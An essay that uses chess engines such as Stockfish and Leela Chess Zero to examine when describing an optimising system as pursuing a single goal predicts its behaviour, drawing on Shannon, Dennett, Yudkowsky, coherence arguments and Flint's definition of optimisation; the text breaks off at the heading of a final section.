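# Describing an optimising system by a single goal: what "it is trying to win" explains about a chess engine, and what it misses

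## What a chess engine computes, and what might be called its goal

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Most people who talk about chess engines, including programmers, say that the engine is trying to win. This is an example of *goal attribution*, which means describing a system as pursuing an outcome in order to predict or explain what it does. People also do this with animals, companies and other software. Chess engines are convenient for studying goal attribution because the rules of chess define winning exactly, and because anyone can read the source code of two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. Most of that code is for assigning numbers to positions and comparing them, and very little of it mentions winning.

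### The payoff, and why an engine has to estimate

The rules of chess assign a value, called the *payoff*, only to a finished game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Players worked out for themselves that a queen is worth more than a pawn and that an exposed king is bad, as neither judgement is in the rules.

Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that, because chess has no dice or hidden cards, every position is already a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly from there. In some games, a short formula is enough to work out which. In Nim, where players remove matches from piles, one writes the size of each pile in binary and checks whether every column has an even number of ones. Nobody has such a formula for chess. The alternative is for a computer to play out every continuation to the end and work backwards. Shannon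 estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a White move and a Black reply make roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs make 10^120 variations. A machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

An engine therefore has to stop at positions where nobody has won yet, and it needs a number for them. The function that supplies the number is the *evaluation function*. Shannon offered one as an illustration, which in condensed notation is:

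score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's, where k is kings, q queens, r rooks, b bishops, n knights, p pawns, w pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward or isolated pawns) and m legal moves. The formula accounts for checkmate by giving the king a value larger than everything else on the board combined, which Shannon admitted was artificial. The 0.5 and the 0.1 were his own rough guesses.

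### A small tree

Suppose White has two moves to choose from. Move A captures a pawn, but Black can answer by taking White's queen. Move B captures nothing and gives White's pieces a little more room.

| White's move | Evaluation right after the move | Evaluation after Black's best reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | −8 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The −8 is one point for the pawn won minus nine for the queen lost. A program that looks one move ahead and maximises the evaluation compares +1 with +0.5 and plays A. *Minimax* search values each White move by the position after the reply that is worst for White, then picks the move with the highest value. It compares −8 with +0.3 and plays B. When it looks more moves ahead, it works back from the end of the tree to the present position, taking the maximum on White's turns and the minimum on Black's.

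Both programs use the same evaluation function but play different moves. Searching one move deeper can reverse the choice again. If White can recapture by taking Black's queen, the count returns to +1 and A is the better move after all. Shannon proposed applying the evaluation only in quiet positions, and following captures, checks and other forcing moves until the exchanges are over.

Modern engines of this type avoid most of the work with a shortcut called *alpha-beta* search. If the program has already scored B at +0.3, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that takes the queen, without checking Black's other replies, because A is then worth at most −8. The shortcut never changes which move minimax selects.

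A *policy* is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every position. Shannon called this a "strategy". A policy need not involve any evaluation. One of Shannon's examples picks a legal move at random. He could usually checkmate it in four or five moves, and he put its chance of beating the grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik at about 10^−75. A real engine's evaluation and search together produce its policy, which is all that a spectator sees.

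### From a weighted sum to a neural network

For seventy years programmers mostly kept the form of Shannon's sum and added terms to it. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* lists the usual ones: material, a table of good and bad squares for each piece, pawn structure, mobility, control of the centre, trapped pieces, king safety, space, and a blending of separate opening and endgame scores. Each of these has several parts. In Stockfish 8, released in 2016, the king-safety score depended on the number and kinds of pieces attacking the squares around the king, how well pawns sheltered it, and penalties for standing where no pawns were left, according to a summary in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Such functions have hundreds of adjustable numbers. A hobby programmer who posted in TalkChess' *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), a thread on a forum for engine authors,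 had tuned 786 of them against 725,000 positions.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added an *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE, a design that came from engines for shogi (Japanese chess). The existing hand-written evaluation computed its score from concepts that experts had chosen. The network computes its score from which piece stands on which square, using weights set by training. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, each taken from a search of moderate depth. The first network therefore learned to estimate the result of a search without running one. Alpha-beta search uses the network's score in the same way it used the hand-written one. Stockfish kept both evaluations until July 2023, when the developers removed the hand-written one from the code. Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024,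 was the first release without it.

The network is large compared with a weighted sum. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, put the first layer at about 10.5 million parameters and the later layers at about 17,500 combined. This lopsided shape makes the network fast because a move changes only a few of the inputs, so the program updates the first layer's output instead of recomputing it.

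Later versions of the network were larger. Stockfish 14 had 45,056 inputs for each side, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. A change logged in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) halved that number by mirroring the board so that the king always stands on the same wing. In a 2025 copy of the source code, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, the first layer is 3,072 units wide, which with 22,528 inputs makes about 69 million weights. In November 2025 the developers redesigned the inputs to include which piece attacks which. The current version, Stockfish 19, was released in September 2026 with a newer network that has inputs for pairs of pawns. The release notes give no parameter count, so 69 million is only a guide to the scale.

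The payoff influences the program's development indirectly, through testing. Volunteers lend computer time to a system that plays each proposed change against the existing program, and the results determine whether the change is accepted. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reports that the redesign of November 2025 won 16,956 games, lost 16,591 and drew 29,877 in its first test. This small surplus of wins, repeated in longer games, justified the redesign without anyone having to show that the new evaluation was more accurate for any particular position.

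### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers launched in 2018, follows the design of AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind. It began with the rules and no other chess knowledge. Its neural network takes a position and gives two outputs. The *policy output* is a probability for each legal move, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The *value output* forecasts the result. AlphaZero expressed this forecast as an expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw.

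The program trains on games it plays against itself. For each position, the training procedure adjusts the value output towards the game's result and the policy output towards the moves that the search examined most. The result is the only evaluation of play that comes from outside the network and its search. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the next round of training.

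Leela's search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, does not work through all moves to a fixed depth. It grows the tree one position at a time, and at each branching point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of the positions found so far behind that move, P is the move's probability from the policy output, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. An unexplored move with a high P gets an early look. If the results are poor, Q drops and the visits go elsewhere. In the small tree above, move A might attract a few visits because captures are often good, and once the search had found the loss of the queen nearly all later visits would go to B. At the end the engine plays the most visited move. The network alone also yields a policy, without any search (whether something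 like look-ahead happens inside it is a separate matter).

Leela's network is much bigger than Stockfish's and runs on a graphics processor, so Leela examines far fewer positions. The Stockfish developers reported that version 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. A Leela network scored all of the hundreds of billions of positions used to train Stockfish 19's network.

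### What the numbers mean

Engines traditionally report evaluations in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. Many programmers think it is a misreading to treat these scores as a quantity like weight or money. In TalkChess' *Statistical interpretation of search and eval scores*, one contributor argued that a score exists to rank positions, and that reading it as pawns or as a probability is a loose conversion done afterwards. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, similarly points out that programs can transform their scores in any way that keeps the moves in the same order.

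For plain minimax the claim is exactly right, because maximum and minimum depend only on which of two numbers is larger. If we replace the four evaluations in the table, from lowest to highest, with 1, 2, 3 and 4, minimax still chooses move B, by 2 to 1, even though the gap of 8.3 pawns between the moves is gone.

On 1 September 2026, Stockfish's developers refitted the engine's displayed scores to two million recent games, so a position formerly shown as 78 centipawns now shows as about 100. The patch changes only the display, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The Stockfish documentation defines a score of +1.0, which once meant an extra pawn, as a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 as close to a certain draw. Equal steps on this scale change the chance of winning by unequal amounts. With the September patch's constants and about three quarters of the material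 still on the board, going from 0 to +1 raises the chance from under 1% to 50%, going from +1 to +2 raises it to about 99%, and going from +2 to +3 adds less than one percentage point.

The claim does not hold for every engine, though. Leela's search averages scores, so the distances between them matter as well as their order. Suppose one move leads equally often to positions worth 0.9 and 0.1, and another always leads to positions worth 0.45. The first has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45. If every score is replaced by its square root, which keeps the scores in the same order, the averages become 0.63 and 0.67, and the second move is ahead. Leela's scores therefore have to be expected results, not just any numbers in the right order, although it too converts them to centipawns for display, as Chess for All Ages' *Winning Percentage to Centipawns* (2019) describes. Stockfish also departs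 slightly from plain minimax. It skips some lines whose scores fall short by a set margin, so a programmer who stretched the internal scores would have to stretch the margins too.

### Three functions under one name

A *utility function* ranks outcomes. "The engine's utility function" can refer to three different things, and arguments about engines go wrong when the speakers mean different ones.

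One thing that might be called the engine's goal is the payoff, which has three values (win, draw and loss) and can be written down in one line. It assigns no value to positions where the game is still going on.

Another thing that might be called the engine's goal is the evaluation function, which gives a number to any position the search reaches. In Stockfish it has millions of parameters. It is the only one of the three that the program uses at nearly every step, since most searches from the middle of a game end long before checkmate.

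The last is a function that an observer fits to the engine's behaviour afterwards, by asking what a system that plays this way would be maximising. It need not appear in the program. *PAWN* (2026) cites piece values that researchers derived from AlphaZero's predicted outcomes, 9.5 for a queen and 5.63 for a rook, which are close to Shannon's 9 and 5 although nobody gave AlphaZero any piece values. Those values come from forecasts of results, but one can also fit a function to a record of moves. Fitting to moves requires a second assumption, about the *planner*, the procedure that turns a utility function into choices. If an engine gives up its queen to force mate ten moves later, an observer who assumes a one-move planner would think it indifferent to queens, while an observer who assumes a deep planner would find the move sensible.

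Between the first Stockfish in 2008 and Stockfish 18, the programmers replaced the evaluation function entirely and rewrote much of the search. *PAWN* estimates the old program's playing strength at 2747 Elo and the new one's at 3692, a gap at which the old program would be expected to win none of a hundred games. The payoff stayed the same throughout. Although it is by far the smallest of the three functions and seldom directly affects which move is chosen, it often describes the engine best.

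## Predicting that an engine will win without predicting its moves

Someone who says that a chess engine is trying to win is predicting how its games will end. They can do this without knowing the source code, the evaluation function or even much about chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of why such predictions work, and his main example was a chess computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

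In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a person playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three strategies for this, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, the person predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the energy of each input through every component until the machine printed its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but that a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to try it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, where it can give reliable predictions such as "It won't reply, because it isn't plugged in."

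From the *design stance*, the person ignores the physics and follows the program's instructions to find the move that the computer will play if nothing malfunctions. She can do this at different levels of detail, from transistors and switches up to the parts of the program that propose moves and test their consequences. Anyone who knows that a program looks one move ahead and counts material can predict that, in the small tree described earlier, it will take a pawn and lose its queen.

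From the *intentional stance*, the person treats the computer as a rational agent. She works out what it would be rational for the computer to do, given the goals she attributes to it (checkmate, and subgoals such as winning pieces and defence), the constraints (the rules and the starting position) and the information it has about the current position. She then predicts that the computer will do it. This assumes that the program is working as designed and that the design is good.

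Dennett claimed that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. Nobody could predict Stockfish by hand either, but anyone can now download the engine and run a copy. If both use one processor thread and search the same fixed number of positions, the copy will play the same moves. This is an exact design-stance prediction, done by machine. However, it gives the engine's move only in positions that the observer has already fed to the copy, so to learn who will win the game this way, she would need a copy of the opponent too.

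Dennett called intentional-stance predictions of single moves "very precarious". They fail if the observer is wrong about the computer's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if she is worse than the computer at finding the best move. The last problem now affects every human who tries to predict a top engine. The stance still helps. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that a typical position has very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen with anything to be said for them, so an observer who knows the goal can mostly ignore the others. If we treat the candidates as equally likely, narrowing 30 moves to six reduces the uncertainty from 4.9 bits to 2.6, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss.

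### Knowing the result but not the moves

The one-goal description is much better for predicting results than moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by asking what he could mean by believing that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would pick whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief about Kasparov changes only his forecast of the final position, where he gives more probability to positions that Kasparov has won.

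Yudkowsky compared predicting an engine's win to being driven to the airport by a friend in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different. He found this remarkable because we usually predict where a process will end by predicting its steps.

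For chess we can put a number on the confidence. Chess players and engine testers measure strength on the Elo scale, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
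| 800 | 0.99 |

If an engine is rated 800 Elo points above its opponent, its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99 points per game. This could mean 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games. The engine's moves are much harder to predict. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a blind guess at the next one is right about 3% of the time. Even an observer who could predict each move with 90% accuracy would have only a 1.5% chance of getting 40 in a row (0.9^40), if her errors were independent.

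The formula uses only the difference in rating, so the forecast is the same for any opponent 800 points below the engine. Against an opponent 1,000 points below, the expected score is 0.997 instead of 0.990. The opening also makes little difference, unless it leaves one side nearly lost. A list of expected moves, by contrast, becomes useless at the first unforeseen reply.

The observer could try to fix the list by adding a move for every possible position. The list would then be the engine's whole policy, and anyone who could produce it unaided could play as well as the engine by following it. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, applies this argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. Programmers who want a program to play better than they do must give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a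 computer's help.

Predicting a win from an engine's rating relies on an assumption about its goal. The rating is only a record of past results, and the Elo formula has no term for a goal, but those results are a guide to the next game only if the engine is still playing for the same thing. In a variant called losing chess, the player who gets rid of all their pieces wins, so an engine's rating at ordinary chess would be a poor guide to its success. The goal also supports predictions that the rating alone doesn't, for instance that the engine will give checkmate if it can do so at once, and that it won't leave its queen to be taken for nothing.

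Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that a forecast of the result contains information that forecasts of the moves leave out. Suppose that at every turn you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and that a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is always the same for both players, but you should still expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue.

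For example, suppose you give Deep Blue a 20% chance each turn of making a move that looks like a blunder, because strong players sometimes make such moves for reasons you can't see. Over 40 moves, each player will make about eight such moves. Deep Blue chose its eight by searching through their consequences, while a random number generator chose RandomBlue's, most of which really are blunders. You should therefore be more pessimistic about your game after a surprising move by Deep Blue, but more optimistic after one by RandomBlue.

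This depends on your being unable to work out all the consequences of your beliefs about the moves, which you could do in a very simple game. For example, someone who knows the binary rule for Nim can predict both the winner and a perfect player's good moves, so attributing a goal to the player adds much less.

### Why a pinball is different

The first reader to reply to Yudkowsky's post objected that we can't calculate how a pinball will bounce off the bumpers, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The reader's point was that this doesn't make gravity intelligent.

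The premise about the bumpers is right. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how errors grow on a simplified table with three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 cm, standing a distance L of 5 cm apart. If we are slightly wrong about where the ball will strike a bumper, we are also slightly wrong about the tilt of the surface there, and the reflection doubles the error in the angle. By the next bumper, our error in position is at least 2L/R times as large, or five times. If we begin with an error the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is 5^12 times as large, or 2.4 cm, and we can't say whether the ball will hit the next bumper.

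The pinball also has an unpredictable path and a predictable end, but we predict its end from the slope of the table. At most points the ball is more likely to roll down towards the hole than up, so we can predict where it will finish. One can invent a goal for anything, but saying that the ball is trying to reach the hole would not change any of our probabilities. If a computer drew the ball's bounces at random from those probabilities, the ball would still fall into the hole, whereas RandomBlue does not win as Deep Blue does.

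The ball and the engine also respond differently to obstacles. Another reader observed that if someone raises the hole or puts a barrier in front of it, the ball stops somewhere else. Gravity never makes water flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later, but an engine will give up its queen to force checkmate several moves later. If the opponent defends against one attack, the engine searches for another way to win, and an observer can predict this without knowing which way it will find.

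One of Yudkowsky's readers gave a simpler example, a thermostat set to 20°C. We know what temperature the room will be, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The heating comes on whenever the room is too cold, so the temperature stays much the same even though the timing of the heating varies. Knowing the target helps us predict an engine for the same reason, though the engine has far more actions to choose from.

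### What the forecast takes for granted

Yudkowsky could be confident of reaching the airport only by assuming that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route and knew the city well enough. Predicting that an engine will win likewise requires assuming that it has a goal, enough skill and beliefs that fit the position, any of which can be missing.

Skill is the easiest to get wrong, because how much is enough depends on the opponent. The expected score of 0.99 falls to 0.50 against an equally strong opponent. Stockfish also has a setting that makes it sometimes choose weaker moves so that beginners have a chance, and an observer who doesn't know the setting is on will overestimate the engine's skill.

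Predicting a move also requires knowing the engine's beliefs about the position. Suppose the operator enters the position incorrectly, so that the engine's internal board has a black knight where the real board has a black bishop. The engine may then move its queen to a square that the bishop attacks. Its goal and skill are unchanged, and the move may be excellent on the internal board. To predict the move, an observer has to reason from that board. This is why Dennett counted misinformation as part of the information an observer should consider.

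Dennett also thought that a prediction might depend on what the computer knows about its opponent, such as that the opponent can't see four moves ahead or likes to exchange knights for bishops. Plain minimax has no such information, so the observer shouldn't expect it to set traps for a particular person.

It can be hard to check these assumptions separately in animals and people. We infer what a creature wants partly from what we think it believes, and vice versa, and Dennett accepted that this is circular. A wrong guess about a desire can hide a wrong guess about a belief. Engines are easier because a programmer can print the internal board and check what position the engine has recorded before asking what it is playing for.

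### Programs that make mistakes

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that Dennett had built too much rationality into the intentional stance. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, Stich (2011) argued that an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and that real people plainly don't. One of his examples is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich concludes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. But an ideally rational agent can't be bad at sums, so anyone who sticks to the ideal can't describe the boy's mistake, let alone predict it. Dennett himself had written that the prediction of lapses is "in principle beyond" the scope of intentional explanation.

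Stich's examples are all of people, but the objection is more serious for chess. Every position is already won, drawn or lost under perfect play, so a player who believed everything that followed from the rules and the position would never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Two such players would be equally strong, and an observer would have to forecast a level score between them. Ratings differ because some players make more mistakes than others. If the intentional stance required ideal rationality, an observer couldn't use it to reach the forecast of 0.99.

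Dennett held that when predictions based on rationality go wrong, the observer first reconsiders what information and goals she has attributed to the system, then drops to the design stance if that doesn't help. People make everyday predictions of error, for example that an opponent will forget about your knight once you move your queen. Dennett regarded these as loose generalisations about human weakness, which would become design-stance or physical-stance predictions if someone made them rigorous.

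This answer works well for a simple program, such as the one that looks only one move ahead, but it isn't enough for a strong engine. Dennett recommended the intentional stance because the design stance had become impractical for the best programs, so he can't rely on the design stance whenever one of those programs makes a mistake. Running a copy of the engine will reproduce the mistake only if the observer already has the position in which it occurs.

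One can also forecast mistakes without knowing the design at all. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, the Buffalo computer scientist Regan models the probability of a move as depending on the player's Elo rating and on how a computer values that move compared with the others.

A simplified rule of this kind (not Regan's own equation) makes the probability of each move proportional to e^(−loss/s), where the loss is how many pawns worse the move is than the best one. The value of s is large for weak players and small for strong ones. If three moves have losses of 0, 0.5 and 3 pawns, a player with s = 1 chooses them 60%, 37% and 3% of the time. A player with s = 0.1 chooses the best move 99% of the time and almost never plays the worst. Both players have the same goal and differ only in how reliably they find the moves that serve it.

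Stich considered a reply along these lines on Dennett's behalf and called it the "soft line". The observer would choose from a range of imperfect agents, each with particular limits on its memory or reasoning, and use whichever best predicted the system. Dennett had doubts, and compared a theory that allowed a fixed level of error to a new rule of chess under which a game could contain up to k illegal moves and still count as legal. I don't think the comparison works against a forecaster, who only wants to know how often the errors will happen and isn't excusing them.

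Dennett's own description of chess is closer to the soft line. He wrote that one starts with a high regard for the computer's rationality and lowers the estimate as its play reveals flaws. An Elo rating is such an estimate. Stich's objection therefore counts against assuming ideal rationality, but an observer can still attribute the goal of winning if she combines it with a realistic level of skill. The objection still has some force when she wants to know which positions an engine will misplay, because two engines with the same rating can have quite different weaknesses. To predict those weaknesses, she usually needs to know something about the engine's design.

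### How real the goal is

In 1971 Dennett declined to say whether a chess computer really has beliefs and desires. His definition of an intentional system requires only that people can predict the system by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and he didn't mind if they preferred other words for these. He considered the choice of stance a practical one. The computer's opponent can use the intentional stance, its programmer the design stance and its repairman the physical stance, without contradicting each other. Stich called this position instrumentalism because it treats beliefs and desires as tools for calculation.

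Dennett went further in *True Believers* (1981), arguing that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the motion of every particle. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker would make to order 500 shares, but they would miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would also have placed the order, with the same effect on the market.

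An observer who runs a copy of Stockfish is in a similar position to the Martians, because she knows every move in advance. If that is all she knows, she has missed that the engine would also have beaten this opponent from a different opening, with different moves. Dennett would say that this pattern is really there in the engine's play, and that "it is trying to win" describes it.

Dennett called this a "milder" realism and put limits on it. The pattern is imperfect, since no system is perfectly rational. Two different sets of beliefs and desires may also predict a system equally well, and better than any others. In that case, he thought, there might be no further fact about which set the system has. He also thought the rationality of a chess computer was "pinched and artificial", because the machine only plays chess.

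Dennett's realism is about behaviour and does not settle what is inside the system. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights a passage in which he separates two claims. The first is that there is a real pattern in what intelligent creatures do. The second is that another pattern in their brains, with roughly the same structure, produces it. He thought that the evidence for the first claim was beyond doubt and that one could reasonably doubt the second.

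An accurate prediction that a machine will try to win doesn't show that the machine itself has that goal. Spectators who expected the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton", to try to win predicted its behaviour well, but the goal belonged to a human player hidden inside the cabinet.

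## When an attributed goal says something and when it fits anything

The spectators who said the Turk was trying to win could have been wrong. If the machine had kept giving its pieces away, they would have stopped saying so. Other attributed goals fit any behaviour. An observer can say that a program that loses every game wants to lose, or that a program that moves at random wants to make exactly those moves. She can't be proved wrong by any game, because she is only redescribing what the program does as a goal.

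### A utility function for every policy

This trick always works, and the proof is short. Take any policy, for example that of a program that writes out its legal moves in alphabetical order and plays the first one. Call the full record of a game its *history*, and define a utility function on histories:

U(history) = 1 if every move the program made is the one its policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

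The alphabetical program always gets a utility of 1, the maximum, so it maximises U perfectly. We could have started with Stockfish's policy, or a beginner's, and reached the same conclusion. We fitted U to the behaviour, and we could write it down only because we already had the policy. It is neither the payoff nor an evaluation function.

U has to assign a single score to the whole game. If it gave one point for each matching move instead, the alphabetical program might lose in ten moves and score ten points, while a program that broke the rule once to escape checkmate and then played alphabetically for another forty moves would score more.

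Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell dealt with an even simpler case in a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. If the reward is always zero, every policy does equally well, so every policy is optimal. Any behaviour therefore fits the hypothesis that the system is indifferent to everything. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which departing from the observed policy loses as much reward as possible and, other things being equal, rewards that are mostly small.

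We could try to exclude U by allowing only utility functions that depend on the result of the game. If we allow ties in the ranking, there are 13 ways to rank a win, a draw and a loss. One ranks all three equally, which is the zero reward again, so we have to exclude that too. The other 12 each rule out some behaviour. A program that moves at random will sooner or later give up each result for each of the others, so none of the 12 fits it. But we would need some reason to think that a system's goal concerns results and not moves. The mathematics doesn't provide one, but for chess engines we have one because their developers test them by results.

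### Why consistent choices are not enough

The same construction is central to a dispute about advanced AI. *Coherence arguments* start from the idea that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and another to swap juice for tea. After three swaps she has her tea back and three fewer pennies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people concluded that a very capable AI would avoid such losses, so it must be a maximiser and would therefore pursue some goal single-mindedly.

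In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted that such an AI would look like a maximiser but denied that the rest follows. One of his examples was a robot that only twitches. Nobody can drain money from it by offering it trades, and it perfectly maximises a utility function like U, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Anyone who predicts that AI will be goal-directed therefore needs a further premise, such as that people will want to build systems that achieve things. Shah thought that people probably would, and objected only to drawing the conclusion from the theorem alone.

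This part of the argument is hard to fault. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates what it did above everything else. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, nevertheless argued that coherence pushes systems towards being goal-directed, by which she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses that when something is worth modelling as a maximiser, it will also seem goal-directed.

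Attributing a goal to the twitching robot is a bad idea, since U just repeats the list of twitches. This suggests we could detect empty goals by checking whether attributing them saves any work compared with listing the behaviour.

### Counting the bits

We can measure the saving by *description length*, the number of bits needed to state a model and then the behaviour given that model. Suppose a program has played 40 moves, each from about 30 legal options. Telling someone who knows the rules which moves it played takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, per move, and about 196 bits in total. If we add that the program "plays a best move", and this leaves two candidates each time, each move takes one bit and the list shrinks to 40 bits.

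| Goal attributed | Bits to state the goal | Bits to state the 40 moves, given the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of zero | Almost none | 196 |
| "Makes exactly these 40 moves" | 196 | 0 |
| "Plays a best move" | One statement for all games | 40 |

The zero reward takes no space to state, but all the moves must still be listed. Stating the tailor-made goal makes that list unnecessary but takes as much space as the list would. Neither description is therefore shorter than a plain list of the moves.

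"Plays a best move" also requires some initial information, because the receiver has to know the rules of chess and what counts as winning. If stating both takes 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte, and only a guess), the saving of 156 bits per game offsets them after about 64 games, and every further game adds to the net saving. The tailor-made goal never produces a net saving because each new game needs another 196 bits.

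The goal still helps predict the moves if the program makes some mistakes. Suppose the program plays one of the two candidates 95% of the time and one of the other 28 moves otherwise. Recording its moves then takes about 1.5 bits each on average, or 59 for the game, still far below 196. A less precise prediction also helps. Dennett (1991) remarked in *Real Patterns* that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves. That leaves three of the 30, or about 63 bits for 40 moves.

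Dennett used description length to say when a pattern is real. He printed six images of 900 dots each, all made from the same row of black bars but with different amounts of random noise. Giving the colour of every dot in such an image always takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, recording which ones takes about 730 bits at best, so describing the bars still saves some. If half are wrong, recording the exceptions takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern exists in some data if a description of the data exists that is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

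In a footnote he considered an attempt to cheat by giving each image a name, such as F, and transmitting only the name. But a system that can name any image of 900 dots needs 2^900 names, and most of these would be about 900 bits long. The same reply works against anyone who names a policy "Bob" and then says the program is "trying to do a Bob", because the receiver needs a dictionary to interpret the word. The length of a description also depends on the language, but the lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This fixed amount matters less as the number of games grows.

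The shortest description isn't always the most useful. Dennett imagined two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Each of Brown's predictions takes more work, so Jones may make more money by placing more bets. Dennett saw no need to call either pattern an illusion.

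Counting bits also ignores how much calculation the receiver has to do. One of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer from about 10^13 of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by working out the state of every cell over a few hundred thousand steps, or by asking what a good move for White would be. The second method is enormously easier, mostly because it avoids calculation rather than because it needs fewer bits. The rule of Life fits in a sentence and, together with the starting arrangement, already determines everything that happens later.

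The figure of 40 bits for a chess game holds only if the receiver can work out which two moves are best, and for most positions nobody can do that with certainty.

### Reaching the same outcome despite interference

Another approach is to look at how a system responds to interference, regardless of the length of the description. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting arrangements, its *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

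His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x and reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a thousandth of that amount downhill. From x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and later estimates rise towards 1.414. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

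With this step size, the program recovers only from values between 0 and about 15, so Flint overstates the range when he writes that the initial estimate can be any number. If someone changes x to −1, the program settles on −1.414 instead, and if they change it to 100, the estimates grow without limit. This isn't a problem for the definition, because Flint himself says that every basin has an edge.

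The definition excludes systems that don't reach the same outcome after being disturbed. If we nudge one of several billiard balls bouncing around a table, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite that we push stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water was there to begin with, and a drop that we take out doesn't go back. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, notes that one can always claim a system was optimising for exactly what happened. Requiring robustness rules out that claim for the billiard balls, because a nudge changes where they end up.

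An observer still has to decide how small the target must be. Every chess game ends eventually, however bad the moves are, so "reaching the end of the game" is a very robust outcome. But it is nearly useless as a goal, because it covers wins, draws and losses alike.

Flint adds a property called *retargetability*. A system is retargetable if a tiny change to it can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. His example is a robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley. If we reverse one sign in the robot's code, it may carry the ball to the top instead. If the ball rolls down on its own, no microscopic change will make it roll anywhere else.

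### Five hard cases

A goal can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

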